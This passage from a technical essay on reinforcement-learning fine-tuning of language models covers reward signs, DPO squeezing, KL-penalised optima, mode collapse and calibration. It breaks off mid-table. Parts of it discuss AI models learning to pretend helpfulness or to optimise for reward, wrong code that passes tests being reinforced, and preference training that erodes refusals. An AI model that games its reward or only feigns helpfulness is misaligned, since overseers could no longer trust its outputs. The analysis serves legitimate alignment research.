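The two halves are equal only when averaged over all possible responses. With eight samples and a success rate of 1%, a training run that uses only successes makes no update 92% of the time, while one that uses only failures makes a small update every time. Their first steps match on average, but each step changes what the model writes next, so the two runs soon diverge.

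*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies the extreme case of random rewards unrelated to the responses. The expected gradient is then exactly zero, but behaviour can still drift because the updates have nonzero variance and the policy responds to them nonlinearly. The paper also lists common features of real training that break exact identities like this one. Nucleus sampling discards unlikely tokens, so the responses no longer follow the model's full distribution. Averaging over tokens makes a response's weight depend on its length. AdamW, the usual optimiser, transforms the gradient before applying it.

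Reusing samples causes another problem because, after the first update, the remaining responses in a batch come from a slightly older model, and the sum in the baseline proof is no longer zero. PPO and GRPO try to correct for this by multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. A ratio computed for the whole response would restore the proof exactly. But both algorithms also clip the ratio, the same limit that reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. The limit is commonly 20%, and it applies to rises in token probability in successful responses and to falls in failed ones. In a successful response, a token that starts at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, while one that starts at 0.01 stops at 0.012, so clipping holds back rare tokens in correct answers.

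Graded rewards break the equality even in an exact step. Suppose a grader gives B1 a score of 1, A1 a score of 0.6 and the wrong answers 0. The average is 0.42, so A1 and B1 are still the only responses with positive advantages. They now supply 72% of the expected push on the first token but only 30% of the push on the answer after A. The pushes from above-average and below-average responses have different directions, and the wrong answers contain no information about the grader's preference for B1 over A1. With a learned reward model, the sign of a response's advantage also depends on the other responses in its group, so the same answer can be above average in one group and below average in another.

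*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that the gradient from responses with positive advantages is 122% as large as the total gradient, and the gradient from those with negative advantages is 92% as large. If both pointed in the same direction, their sizes would add up to 100%, so much of each must cancel the other. The negative half is 28° from the total gradient and the positive half is 40.5° from it, and the paper concludes that learning is driven more by correcting errors than by reinforcing success. The measurements don't establish this, because with right-or-wrong rewards both angles would be zero if the gradients were computed exactly. The smaller angle may only mean that the negative half is a less noisy estimate of the same gradient.

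### Training on only one half

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested each half separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight sampled responses per problem and a reward of +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. One run used only the correct responses and another only the incorrect ones. They then drew 256 responses to each test problem and estimated pass@k (at least one correct answer in k attempts):

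| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with weights +0.1 and −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct response improved almost as much on single attempts as one trained with GRPO, and it kept the base model's success rate over 256 attempts. A model trained only on correct responses gave less varied responses, and its pass@k on MATH was below the base model's from k = 4 onwards. The AIME figures deserve less weight because the test has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.6 points is a difference of two problems.

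The contrast was sharper with Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained in a mode that skips its usual long reasoning. Training only on incorrect responses raised its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with long reasoning. GRPO reached 93.9%, while training only on correct responses produced no improvement.

Their explanation is that penalties spread probability over alternatives that were already likely under the base model, while rewards concentrate it on the response the model wrote. This is accurate for a single sample. But with weights of +1 and −1, training on correct responses minimises −p, where p is the probability of a correct response, and training on incorrect ones minimises 1 − p. These objectives differ only by a constant, so an exact gradient step would change the model identically in both runs, including the variety of its responses. The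 gap between 96.9% and 91.2% must come from sampling noise, clipping or length, or the several updates made on each batch.

Chung and colleagues' account of baselines fits these results well. By that account, training only on correct responses, which has a baseline of 0, should quickly narrow the model's range of responses, while training only on incorrect ones, which has a baseline of 1, should preserve it. Zhu and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions fell quickly in the first run and stayed near its original level in the second. The version with weights of +0.1 and −1 also preserved variety, as expected from its equivalent baseline of 0.91.

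Their explanation still holds in part after the comparison, because updates from failures stop when the model stops failing, while updates from successes continue. Suppose a model always answers correctly and begins with A 69% of the time. If seven of its next eight responses begin with A, training on successes raises A's logit by another 0.19 on average, even though responses that begin with A earn no more reward than the others. Over a long run on problems the model has already solved, these chance updates can make it stop using some correct methods.

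Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declines after hundreds of steps of training on incorrect responses alone. The version that also trains on correct responses, with a small weight, doesn't have this problem.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found less favourable results. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as the method that learns from both kinds of response.

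- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either half alone, but less than with both.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from another model's responses, got worse with either half alone and improved steadily only with both.
- Qwen3-8B-Base began to guess answers without working when it trained only on successes. When it trained only on failures, its reward fluctuated without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters.

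Even on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training on failures alone matched DAPO's pass@32 but didn't exceed it. Tang and colleagues conclude that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds only for certain models. Each penalty may move probability to whatever alternatives the model has, which would explain the garbled output. A model with plausible alternatives moves towards those, but without them, repeated penalties can leave it writing nonsense, with no positive updates to correct it.

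Both studies found that training on successes lowers entropy, while training on failures preserves it. Tang and colleagues also found that responses became shorter when training used only successes and longer when it used only failures. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern outside mathematics, for Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards favour the most direct route to an answer. Averaging the loss over the tokens of each response could have a similar effect, because it gives more weight to each token in a short response. Short successes would then be reinforced most, and short failures suppressed most.

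Tang and colleagues then trained on both successes and failures and varied their weights. Giving successes more weight made the training reward rise faster and reduced variety, and giving failures more weight did the opposite. The best validation results came from weighting successes half as much as failures. Doubling the weight on successes had about the same effect as halving the weight on failures, as expected if the optimiser largely cancels changes in overall scale. On balance, these experiments support using failures to keep the model from narrowing its responses too early, but not the stronger claim that failures provide a better objective.

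### When a check can only reject

Negative weights look more attractive when a checker can detect errors but can't confirm success. For example, a program that fails a public test has a bug, but one that passes may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this for Qwen3-4B. On the CodeContests programming benchmark, 21% of the solutions that passed the public tests were wrong, and on another benchmark, TACO, 65% were. When the model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, 96% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but it caught only one in eight of its wrong answers.

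NOPO never uses an accepted response as a positive example and only pushes down rejected ones. The push on a response weakens as its probability falls below its probability under a reference model, and the whole update is multiplied by the fraction of the group that passed the check. If all 16 responses fail, the update is zero, because the failures don't indicate where the probability should go.

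On CodeContests, the results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Larger weight on failures | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

NOPO did best over many attempts, but with a single attempt it barely improved on the base model. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, its pass@1 was slightly below the base model's. For a user who wants one answer, GRPO was clearly better, even with an unreliable check.

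Xu and colleagues argue that rewarding accepted responses directly reinforces shortcuts that pass the tests, and that NOPO avoids this, but the identity casts doubt on their argument. GRPO subtracts the group average, so before it divides by the standard deviation, each failure's weight is minus the fraction of the group that passed. NOPO gives failures the same weight. When the policy equals the reference model, as at the start of training, NOPO's update is the part of that GRPO gradient that comes from failures. The expected update therefore raises p, the probability that a solution passes the check, whether or not it is correct. Wrong solutions that pass gain as much, relative to correct ones, as they would if the program rewarded them.

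So the gains must come from later in training or from noise. A wrong solution that passes can't reinforce itself through a lucky run of samples, and the shrinking push limits how far the policy moves. Both effects would preserve variety, which matches the large advantage at 512 attempts. Xu and colleagues interpret that advantage as proof that the model can solve problems the base model can't. But a base model that fails a problem 512 times may still solve it once in, say, 5,000 attempts, so NOPO could also have produced these results by making rare solutions more common.

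### Pushing down text from elsewhere

When the model writes its own training responses, a penalized response soon becomes too unlikely to appear in the samples, so the penalties stop. With a fixed dataset, training penalizes the same response on every pass, even after the model has become unlikely to produce it.

Penalising a token changes its logit by −(1 − p_k), which approaches −1 as the token becomes rare, so the push doesn't fade. Rewarding a token changes its logit by 1 − p_k, which approaches zero as the token becomes certain. A token's log probability has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit.

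Off-policy, subtracting a baseline does create a new objective, and that objective has no stopping point. In the A/B example, training on the 580 correct responses from the base model stops when A reaches 69%. Training could instead use all 1,000 responses, with fixed weights of +0.42 for correct ones and −0.58 for incorrect ones. Because these weights add up to zero over the dataset, the average push on A's logit is −0.064 whatever the current policy is. Every pass lowers A's logit by the same amount, even after the model has learned to give the right answer after A every time. With fresh samples, the push would have vanished by then.

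Penalising an unlikely wrong response can also make a good response less likely and lower the average reward. In the version with four logits, pushing down B2, the wrong answer with a probability of 0.02, changes its logit by −0.98 and raises the logits of A1 and A2 by 0.40 each and that of B1 by 0.18. After one step, the probabilities of A1 and A2 have each risen from 0.40 to 0.42, but that of B1, which is correct, has fallen from 0.18 to 0.15. The average reward has dropped from 0.580 to 0.573.

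Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They used it to explain a puzzle in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. If y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and P_ref the probability under a reference model, the DPO loss for a pair is

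−log σ(β [log(P(y⁺)/P_ref(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P_ref(y⁻))]),

where β is a positive constant. Developers often take the pairs from an existing dataset. When such training runs for too long, even the preferred responses become less likely.

The loss can fall even as both responses become less likely, because it depends only on the gap between their log probabilities. Suppose both start with probability 0.40, and training lowers the preferred response to 0.20 and the rejected one to 0.02. The preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen, but 78% of the probability is on responses that the labeller didn't assess and the loss doesn't include.

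In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where that probability goes. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and the lost probability went mostly to harmless variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most.

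This can't happen in the A/B example, where each probability can change independently. A small DPO step changes the log probability of the preferred response in proportion to

‖∇log P(y⁺)‖² − ∇log P(y⁺) · ∇log P(y⁻).

This is never negative when every context has separate logits. In a real network, which shares weights across contexts, the second term can exceed the first when the responses have similar representations. Training then makes both responses less likely and moves the model towards whatever lies in the direction of the difference between them. For example, "No" and "Never" are similar, so most of the difference between them has little to do with refusing.

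Razin and colleagues found the same failure in safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. This filtering also worked better than the usual remedy of adding the next-token loss on the preferred response.

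Other remedies weaken the penalties, and filtered imitation drops them altogether. The loss that NOPO borrows multiplies the push on a rejected response by 2σ(βΔ), where Δ is the response's log probability minus its value under the reference model. With β = 1, a response that has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability gets 18% of the original push. DPO also has a factor that shrinks as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows, relative to the reference model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that this factor often shrinks too little for rejected responses that were already unlikely, and attributes the squeezing to those responses.

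Fresh samples reduce the danger but don't remove it, because long responses contain some unlikely tokens. *SPS* (2026) reports squeezing in models trained with GRPO, and the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a score that identifies harmful tokens before GRPO updates on them. Experiments by Tang and colleagues are consistent with the arithmetic. Entropy fell when they strengthened the penalty on the least likely tokens in failed responses and rose when they strengthened it on the most likely ones.

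### Correcting a model's own mistakes

The natural language processing researcher Yoav Goldberg made a more general case for negative feedback in a 2023 essay, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Demonstrations contain only correct answers, and the teacher chooses them. A learner can fit all of them and still hold a false belief that none of them contradicts. For example, a student who has seen only sums like 12 + 34 = 46 might conclude that each column adds up separately, and that 17 + 25 is 312. More examples of the same kind won't correct this belief. The student can discover the error by giving an answer that the teacher marks wrong.

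Goldberg was particularly concerned with factual questions. A developer who writes a demonstration doesn't know which facts the model has learned. If the demonstration includes a fact the model hasn't learned, training on it may teach the model to answer confidently even when it lacks the facts. When the model writes the answers itself, penalizing wrong ones discourages guessing.

The argument is a good reason to test a model on its own answers, but it doesn't show that the feedback has to be negative. If the student sometimes carries correctly, rewarding those answers gives the same expected update as penalising the others. If the student never gets the sum right, p is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights, so ∇p is also zero and the penalties on the wrong answers cancel on average. Individual penalties will still move the student from one wrong answer to another, but it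 can only reach the right one by chance, so a demonstration would be far more useful.

Penalties for guessing also need an acceptable alternative. If the model sometimes says it doesn't know, and the reward for this is higher than for a wrong answer, training can make it say so more often. If it never says so, the probability taken from a penalized guess will mostly go to the next most plausible guess. The checker also needs the correct answer, which is hardest to obtain for questions where people make the same mistake as the model.

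When a penalty stops a model from giving a false answer to one question, the model may have revised a belief that also affects its answers to many other questions, or it may only have learned to avoid that sentence. The reward depends on what the model writes, so it is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires testing the model on questions that the training didn't cover.

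## Whether reward training conditions the base model or maximises the score

The updates derived so far depend only on the reward. RLHF usually also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and this KL penalty gives training a definite end point. The main argument for describing a reward-trained model as a conditioned predictor is based on that end point.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

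Let P₀(y) be the probability of response y under the base model. (In practice, developers often measure the penalty from the model after supervised fine-tuning.) The penalised objective is

J_β = Σ_y P(y) R(y) − β KL(P‖P₀), with KL(P‖P₀) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/P₀(y)),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Now define a second distribution,

P*(y) = P₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(y) = β log(P*(y)/P₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels P₀ and leaves

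J_β = β log Z − β KL(P‖P*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising the divergence from P*, and that the best possible policy is P*.

In the A/B example with β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of each correct response by exp(1/0.5) = 7.39 and leaves the probabilities of the wrong responses unchanged. Dividing by the new total gives probabilities of 0.628 for A1, 0.085 for A2, 0.283 for B1 and 0.004 for B2. The average reward rises from 0.58 to 0.91. A1 is still 2.2 times as likely as B1, as in the base model, because both got the same multiplier.

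As β falls towards zero, the probability of a wrong response also approaches zero, and the probabilities of A1 and B1 approach 0.69 and 0.31. This limit is the base model's distribution conditioned on success, which filtered imitation also reached by discarding failures.

Without the penalty (β = 0), every policy that always ends in 1 gets the maximum reward, including one that always writes A1 and one that always writes B1. With even a tiny penalty, the mixture of 69% and 31% is the best of these policies.

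### Rewards as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and P* is the posterior. If a sampler draws responses from the base model, accepts every correct one, and accepts each wrong one with probability exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, the accepted responses follow P* with β = 0.5 exactly. Training with the KL penalty teaches the policy to generate responses from this distribution directly.

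Korbak and colleagues contrast this with plain reward maximisation, whose optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and argue that neither poor exploration nor a flawed reward causes it. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we wouldn't want a model that could write only the single best text. A full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty.

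The Bayesian reading separates the choice of target from the method for reaching it. Someone who wants a model that never swears can define the target as the base model's distribution over responses, excluding any that contain a swear word. They can then either train the model towards that target or filter its outputs as it writes them. A bad result could come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one, and these problems need different fixes.

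Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a penalty for diverging from the base model leads to degenerate text. Generative distributional control, which isn't reinforcement learning, minimises divergence from a target distribution and gets results comparable to reward maximisation with the penalty. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises divergence, not because it maximises reward. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the targets in both successful methods also include the preference. Minimising divergence from the base model without any reward would leave the model unchanged.

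They also note that the Bayesian view had not explained why, in an earlier set of RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The formula partly explains this. If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimum at strength β has an average reward σ²/β above the base model's and a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this compares the optima for different values of β, whereas the experiments followed single runs that may never have reached an optimum.

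### Small differences in reward

The example has been kind to the conditioning view because both correct responses earn the same reward. Suppose instead that a grader slightly prefers B1 and gives it 1.1. The odds of B1 against A1 are now their odds in the base model, 0.45, multiplied by exp(0.1/β):

| β | B1's share of correct responses, equal rewards | B1's share, if B1 earns 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
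| 0.5 | 31% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 99.99% |

At β = 0.01, the policy is about 9,900 times as likely to write B1 as A1, so it almost never writes A1, even though both are correct and the base model gave A1 a higher probability. For most purposes this is the same as maximising the score, although the formula hasn't changed.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the log odds between two responses at the optimum equal their log odds under the base model plus their difference in reward divided by β, the weight on the KL penalty. If the base model gives two responses probabilities of 0.40 and 0.18, and the less likely one scores 0.1 higher, they become equally likely at β = 0.1/log(0.40/0.18) ≈ 0.125. Above that value, the optimum favours the response that was more likely under the base model,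 and below it, the one with the higher score. At β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

Learned reward models make this worse because they give almost no two responses the same score. A score gap of 2 corresponds to labeller odds of about 7 to 1. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the base model's odds by about 7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by exp(20), or nearly 500 million, as if ten independent labellers had each supplied the same evidence. The formula also amplifies the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates a confident tone by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the odds of a confident response over an equally good modest one are multiplied by 148.

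Hubinger and colleagues note that many rewards don't correspond to an obvious condition. A reward of 1 when a cat is in the picture corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there, but a score for how beautiful people find a picture might correspond to a more beautiful world, one rater's taste, or an artist flattering that rater. They suggest asking people for the probability that a response has some property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, the formula then multiplies the base probability by the stated probability, which is an ordinary Bayesian update. Failing that, they recommend at least bounding the reward to limit how far the update can go.

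The formula can't settle the dispute on its own, because it fits any policy whose responses all have some probability under the base model. Such a policy P is the exact posterior for the reward β log(P(y)/P₀(y)). Even a model that wrote only B1 would count as the base model conditioned on "the response is B1". The conditioning hypothesis is informative about a trained model only if people can state the condition in advance, such as "this response is rated well", and the model still behaves as that condition predicts on prompts outside the training set.

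### What could replace the predictor

Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis also concerns the computation inside the network, which the formula doesn't describe. They give two accounts of how reward training might turn a predictor into a system that works out what will score well. In the first, the result depends heavily on the history of training. A good predictor of human text must contain some machinery for long-term planning, because people plan. Training for helpfulness might first make the model predict a very helpful agent, then discard everything in that prediction except the agent's optimisation, which would now choose the model's outputs directly. In the second, training finds the simplest system that scores well, regardless of where it began. An ordinary prompt supplies the condition in its text, but after reward training the weights have to store it. If the condition is complicated,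 a system with a simple goal that works out during use what will earn a high reward might be more compact than a predictor that stores the condition.

Hubinger and colleagues find the hypothesis more likely to hold if the result of training depends on the model's history, because reward training starts from a model they take to be a predictor. Developers can also help preserve that predictor with a KL penalty or by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reward training, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Both methods keep the model able to predict text in general instead of only the behaviour of one helpful character.

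Even if reward training conditions the base model, the reward may not determine which condition results. Training for helpfulness could condition the model on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would score equally well in training.

A decision transformer avoids some of this ambiguity. It learns through supervised training, without a policy gradient, to predict the reward first and then the response that earned it. Developers can then put the level of reward they want, such as a high one, in the input and let the model continue. In the A/B example, a perfect decision transformer given "reward 1" would write A1 69% of the time and B1 31% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues warn that asking for a reward far above anything in the training data can backfire, because the model has no examples of it.

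### No penalty, or an early stop

The conditioning argument describes the optimum of a penalised objective. Some RLVR methods, including DAPO, omit the penalty, and every real training run stops after a limited number of steps.

Without a penalty, the policy gradient doesn't preserve the base model's proportions even when the rewards are equal. In the version of the A/B example with one logit for each of the four responses, the expected update on a correct response's logit is its probability times 1 − p, where p is the success rate. A1's logit therefore rises by 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168, while B1's rises by 0.18 × 0.42 = 0.076, and A1's share of the correct responses grows at every step. If we follow the exact gradient in very small steps, that share is 81% by the time the success rate reaches 91%, and 93% by the time it reaches 99%. Under the penalised optimum, it would be 69% throughout.

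*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a model of this kind, if one correct solution starts out more likely than all the others, it eventually takes all the probability, even though its reward is no higher. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) adds sampling noise and proves that, with small enough steps and no penalty, the policy still ends up on a single answer with probability 1. Both proofs assume each answer has its own logit. In a real network, answers share weights, which could speed up this concentration of probability or work against it.

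*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the expected-reward objective itself. On that view, a KL penalty only counteracts a pressure that is always present, so developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that outcomes that are already common no longer have an advantage. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining during training without a KL penalty. Adding one preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. The penalty is worthwhile if the base model is already fairly capable, but it mostly holds back learning if the base model is weak.

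Stopping training early also keeps the policy near the base model, and Hubinger and colleagues thought it might be nearly as good as a penalty. They cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which compared runs at the same KL divergence from the starting model. An explicit penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training, but not the score from a better reward model used as a proxy for true quality. As Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, policies of equal quality can still differ. In the four-logit example, an unpenalised run stopped at a success rate of 91% gives A1 a probability of 0.74 and B1 0.17, while the penalised optimum with the same success rate gives them 0.63 and 0.28. Only the penalised policy is the base model updated on evidence, though a user who sees only whether the answers are correct couldn't tell the two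 apart.

### The two directions of KL divergence

A popular explanation for narrow outputs is the direction of the KL divergence that training minimises. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so a training method can minimise either the forward direction, KL(target‖policy), or the reverse, KL(policy‖target). Forward KL is large when the policy rarely produces something the target often produces, while reverse KL is large when the policy produces something the target rarely does.

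Suppose the target distribution gives A1 a probability of 0.69 and B1 a probability of 0.31. A policy that always writes A1 has a reverse divergence of only 0.37, because A1 is common under the target, but its forward divergence is infinite, because it never writes B1. The base model has a forward divergence of 0.54, but its reverse divergence is infinite, because it sometimes writes wrong answers that the target excludes. This is why forward KL is usually said to cover all modes and reverse KL to seek one, where a mode is a cluster of likely responses.

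Hubinger and colleagues used this to explain why RLHF narrows a model's outputs. Pretraining minimises the forward divergence from human text, which makes the model assign some probability to everything people write and, as a side effect, to things nobody would write. If human approval measures how likely a person is to say something, RLHF minimises the reverse divergence, which makes the model avoid things people wouldn't say but lets it leave out some of what they would. They thought some narrowing might be good for safety, since a model meant to predict people shouldn't often say things that no person would.

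GX-Chen and colleagues show that the summary holds mainly for models that are too limited to match the target. In the textbook case, a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two humps. Minimising the forward divergence spreads the curve over both humps, while minimising the reverse divergence puts it on one. A flexible model can match both humps, which brings both divergences to zero. If such a model reaches its optimum and its outputs are narrow, the target must be narrow.

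GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. They present collapse as the natural result of solving the problem correctly, but their formula doesn't fully account for this experiment. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so the runs that settled on 2 can't have been at the optimum. The winner-take-all dynamics explain those runs better.

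Their remedy changes the target by adding β log(P₀(z)/P₀(y)) to the reward of each good response y, where z is a good response with high probability under the base model. In the A/B example with β = 0.5, this raises B1's reward from 1 to 1.40 and makes B1 exactly as likely as A1. With it, in many of the runs, the model learned to write both numbers about equally often.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) disagrees, arguing that methods such as GRPO are prone to collapse because they minimise a reverse KL divergence. It is right that the direction of the divergence can matter before training reaches the optimum, and most training stops before that point. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that, in its experiments, models with a reverse penalty settled on one style of solution, while models with a forward penalty kept several. On problems unlike those in training, the models with a reverse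 penalty solved only about 85% of what they could solve before.

This doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, because reversing the penalty also changes the target. With the penalty KL(P₀‖P), the optimum is

P(y) = β P₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. When B1 earns 1.1 and β is 0.01, this gives A1 a probability of about 4%, compared with one part in 9,900 under the usual penalty. The forward penalty is gentler, but it doesn't prevent concentration. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that everything except the best strategy together gets at most β(1 − P₀(best))/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. In the example this limit is 8%, and it shrinks in proportion to β.

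Training code makes the distinction even harder to draw. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that several common implementations of the KL penalty don't produce the gradient their developers intended. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO may in effect have used the forward penalty when its designers intended the reverse one.

In experiments, reinforcement learning usually preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, which also seems to contradict the slogan. Lambert explains that the forward divergence in fine-tuning is measured from the new data, and to cover those data the model takes probability away from its earlier behaviour. Reinforcement learning can move the responses the model already samples towards higher reward and leave the rest alone. The forward penalty in *The Choice of Divergence* is measured from the original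 model, so it acts like rehearsal of old material. We therefore can't predict much from whether a divergence is called forward or reverse until we know which two distributions it compares.

### Calibration before and after

The best-known measurement of how reward training changes a model's probabilities is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and took the probability of a single token as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that calibration can get worse while accuracy improves.

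In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same holds beyond single-letter answers, for open questions where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. They sampled many answers to each question, used another language model to group them by meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence.

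The experiments covered Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model answered in a single word, in a sentence or after a chain of thought. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any format. A model trained with DPO was badly miscalibrated, while a version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated.

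Their explanation starts from the next-token loss. If a base model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the answers it rated most likely. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts writing. With a chain of thought it often can't, because it can't predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Consistent with this, base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned first, without any reward training. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a reward-trained model that reasons at length therefore mixes the effect of reward training with the effect of reasoning.

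The chat format is another confound. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that chat models are considerably more confident in an answer when the transcript presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on rewordings of the same question. The base model was about as well calibrated on one wording as on several together, while the chat model's answers depended more on the wording. *BaseCal* (2026) follows Olmo 2 through its post-training stages on trivia questions. This is a better design because the model family and the data stay the same. The paper attributes overconfidence to instruction tuning as well as RLHF, so reward can't be the only cause.

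The reward itself can also cause overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that reward models often score confident responses higher, whether or not those responses are right. It also notes that a chat model's stated confidence, the percentage it gives when asked, can be better calibrated than its token probabilities. In that case, training has made the token probabilities less reliable without erasing the model's information about its uncertainty.

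Some of the damage to calibration is easy to undo. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a DPO model. Dividing all the model's logits by a constant, which flattens every distribution in the same way, cut the error to 0.113, and further fine-tuning aimed at calibration cut it to 0.024. But a low error isn't enough by itself, since training for calibration alone brought the error close to zero by making the model guess at random, with an accuracy of 25%.

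Conditioning on success makes a model overconfident, so lost calibration doesn't show that the model has stopped being a predictor, as many people assume. Suppose a model can't tell apart the questions in a set where the answer is 1 for 70% of them and 2 for the other 30%. A calibrated model answers 1 with probability 0.7. If we sample its answers and keep the correct ones, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all samples are correct 1s and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% are correct 2s. A model fitted to the kept answers says 1 with probability 0.49/0.58 = 0.84, although 1 is still correct only 70% of the time. The penalised optimum gives about the same probability at β = 0.5, and 0.99 at β = 0.1. Miscalibration does show that the model's probabilities no longer forecast text or truth, but the exact posterior given "this response is correct" would also be miscalibrated.

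### Variety, and the case of text-davinci-002

A loss of variety would be evidence against conditioning if the responses had equal rewards, because the posterior would then keep the base model's proportions. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarising posts and following instructions. The models trained with RLHF coped better with inputs unlike those in training, but their responses to any one prompt were much more alike. A learned reward model scored the responses, so the rewards weren't equal, and a sharply peaked posterior could have produced the same result.

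How much variety a model loses also depends on how researchers measure it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model that had already been through post-training, on open-ended chat requests:

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
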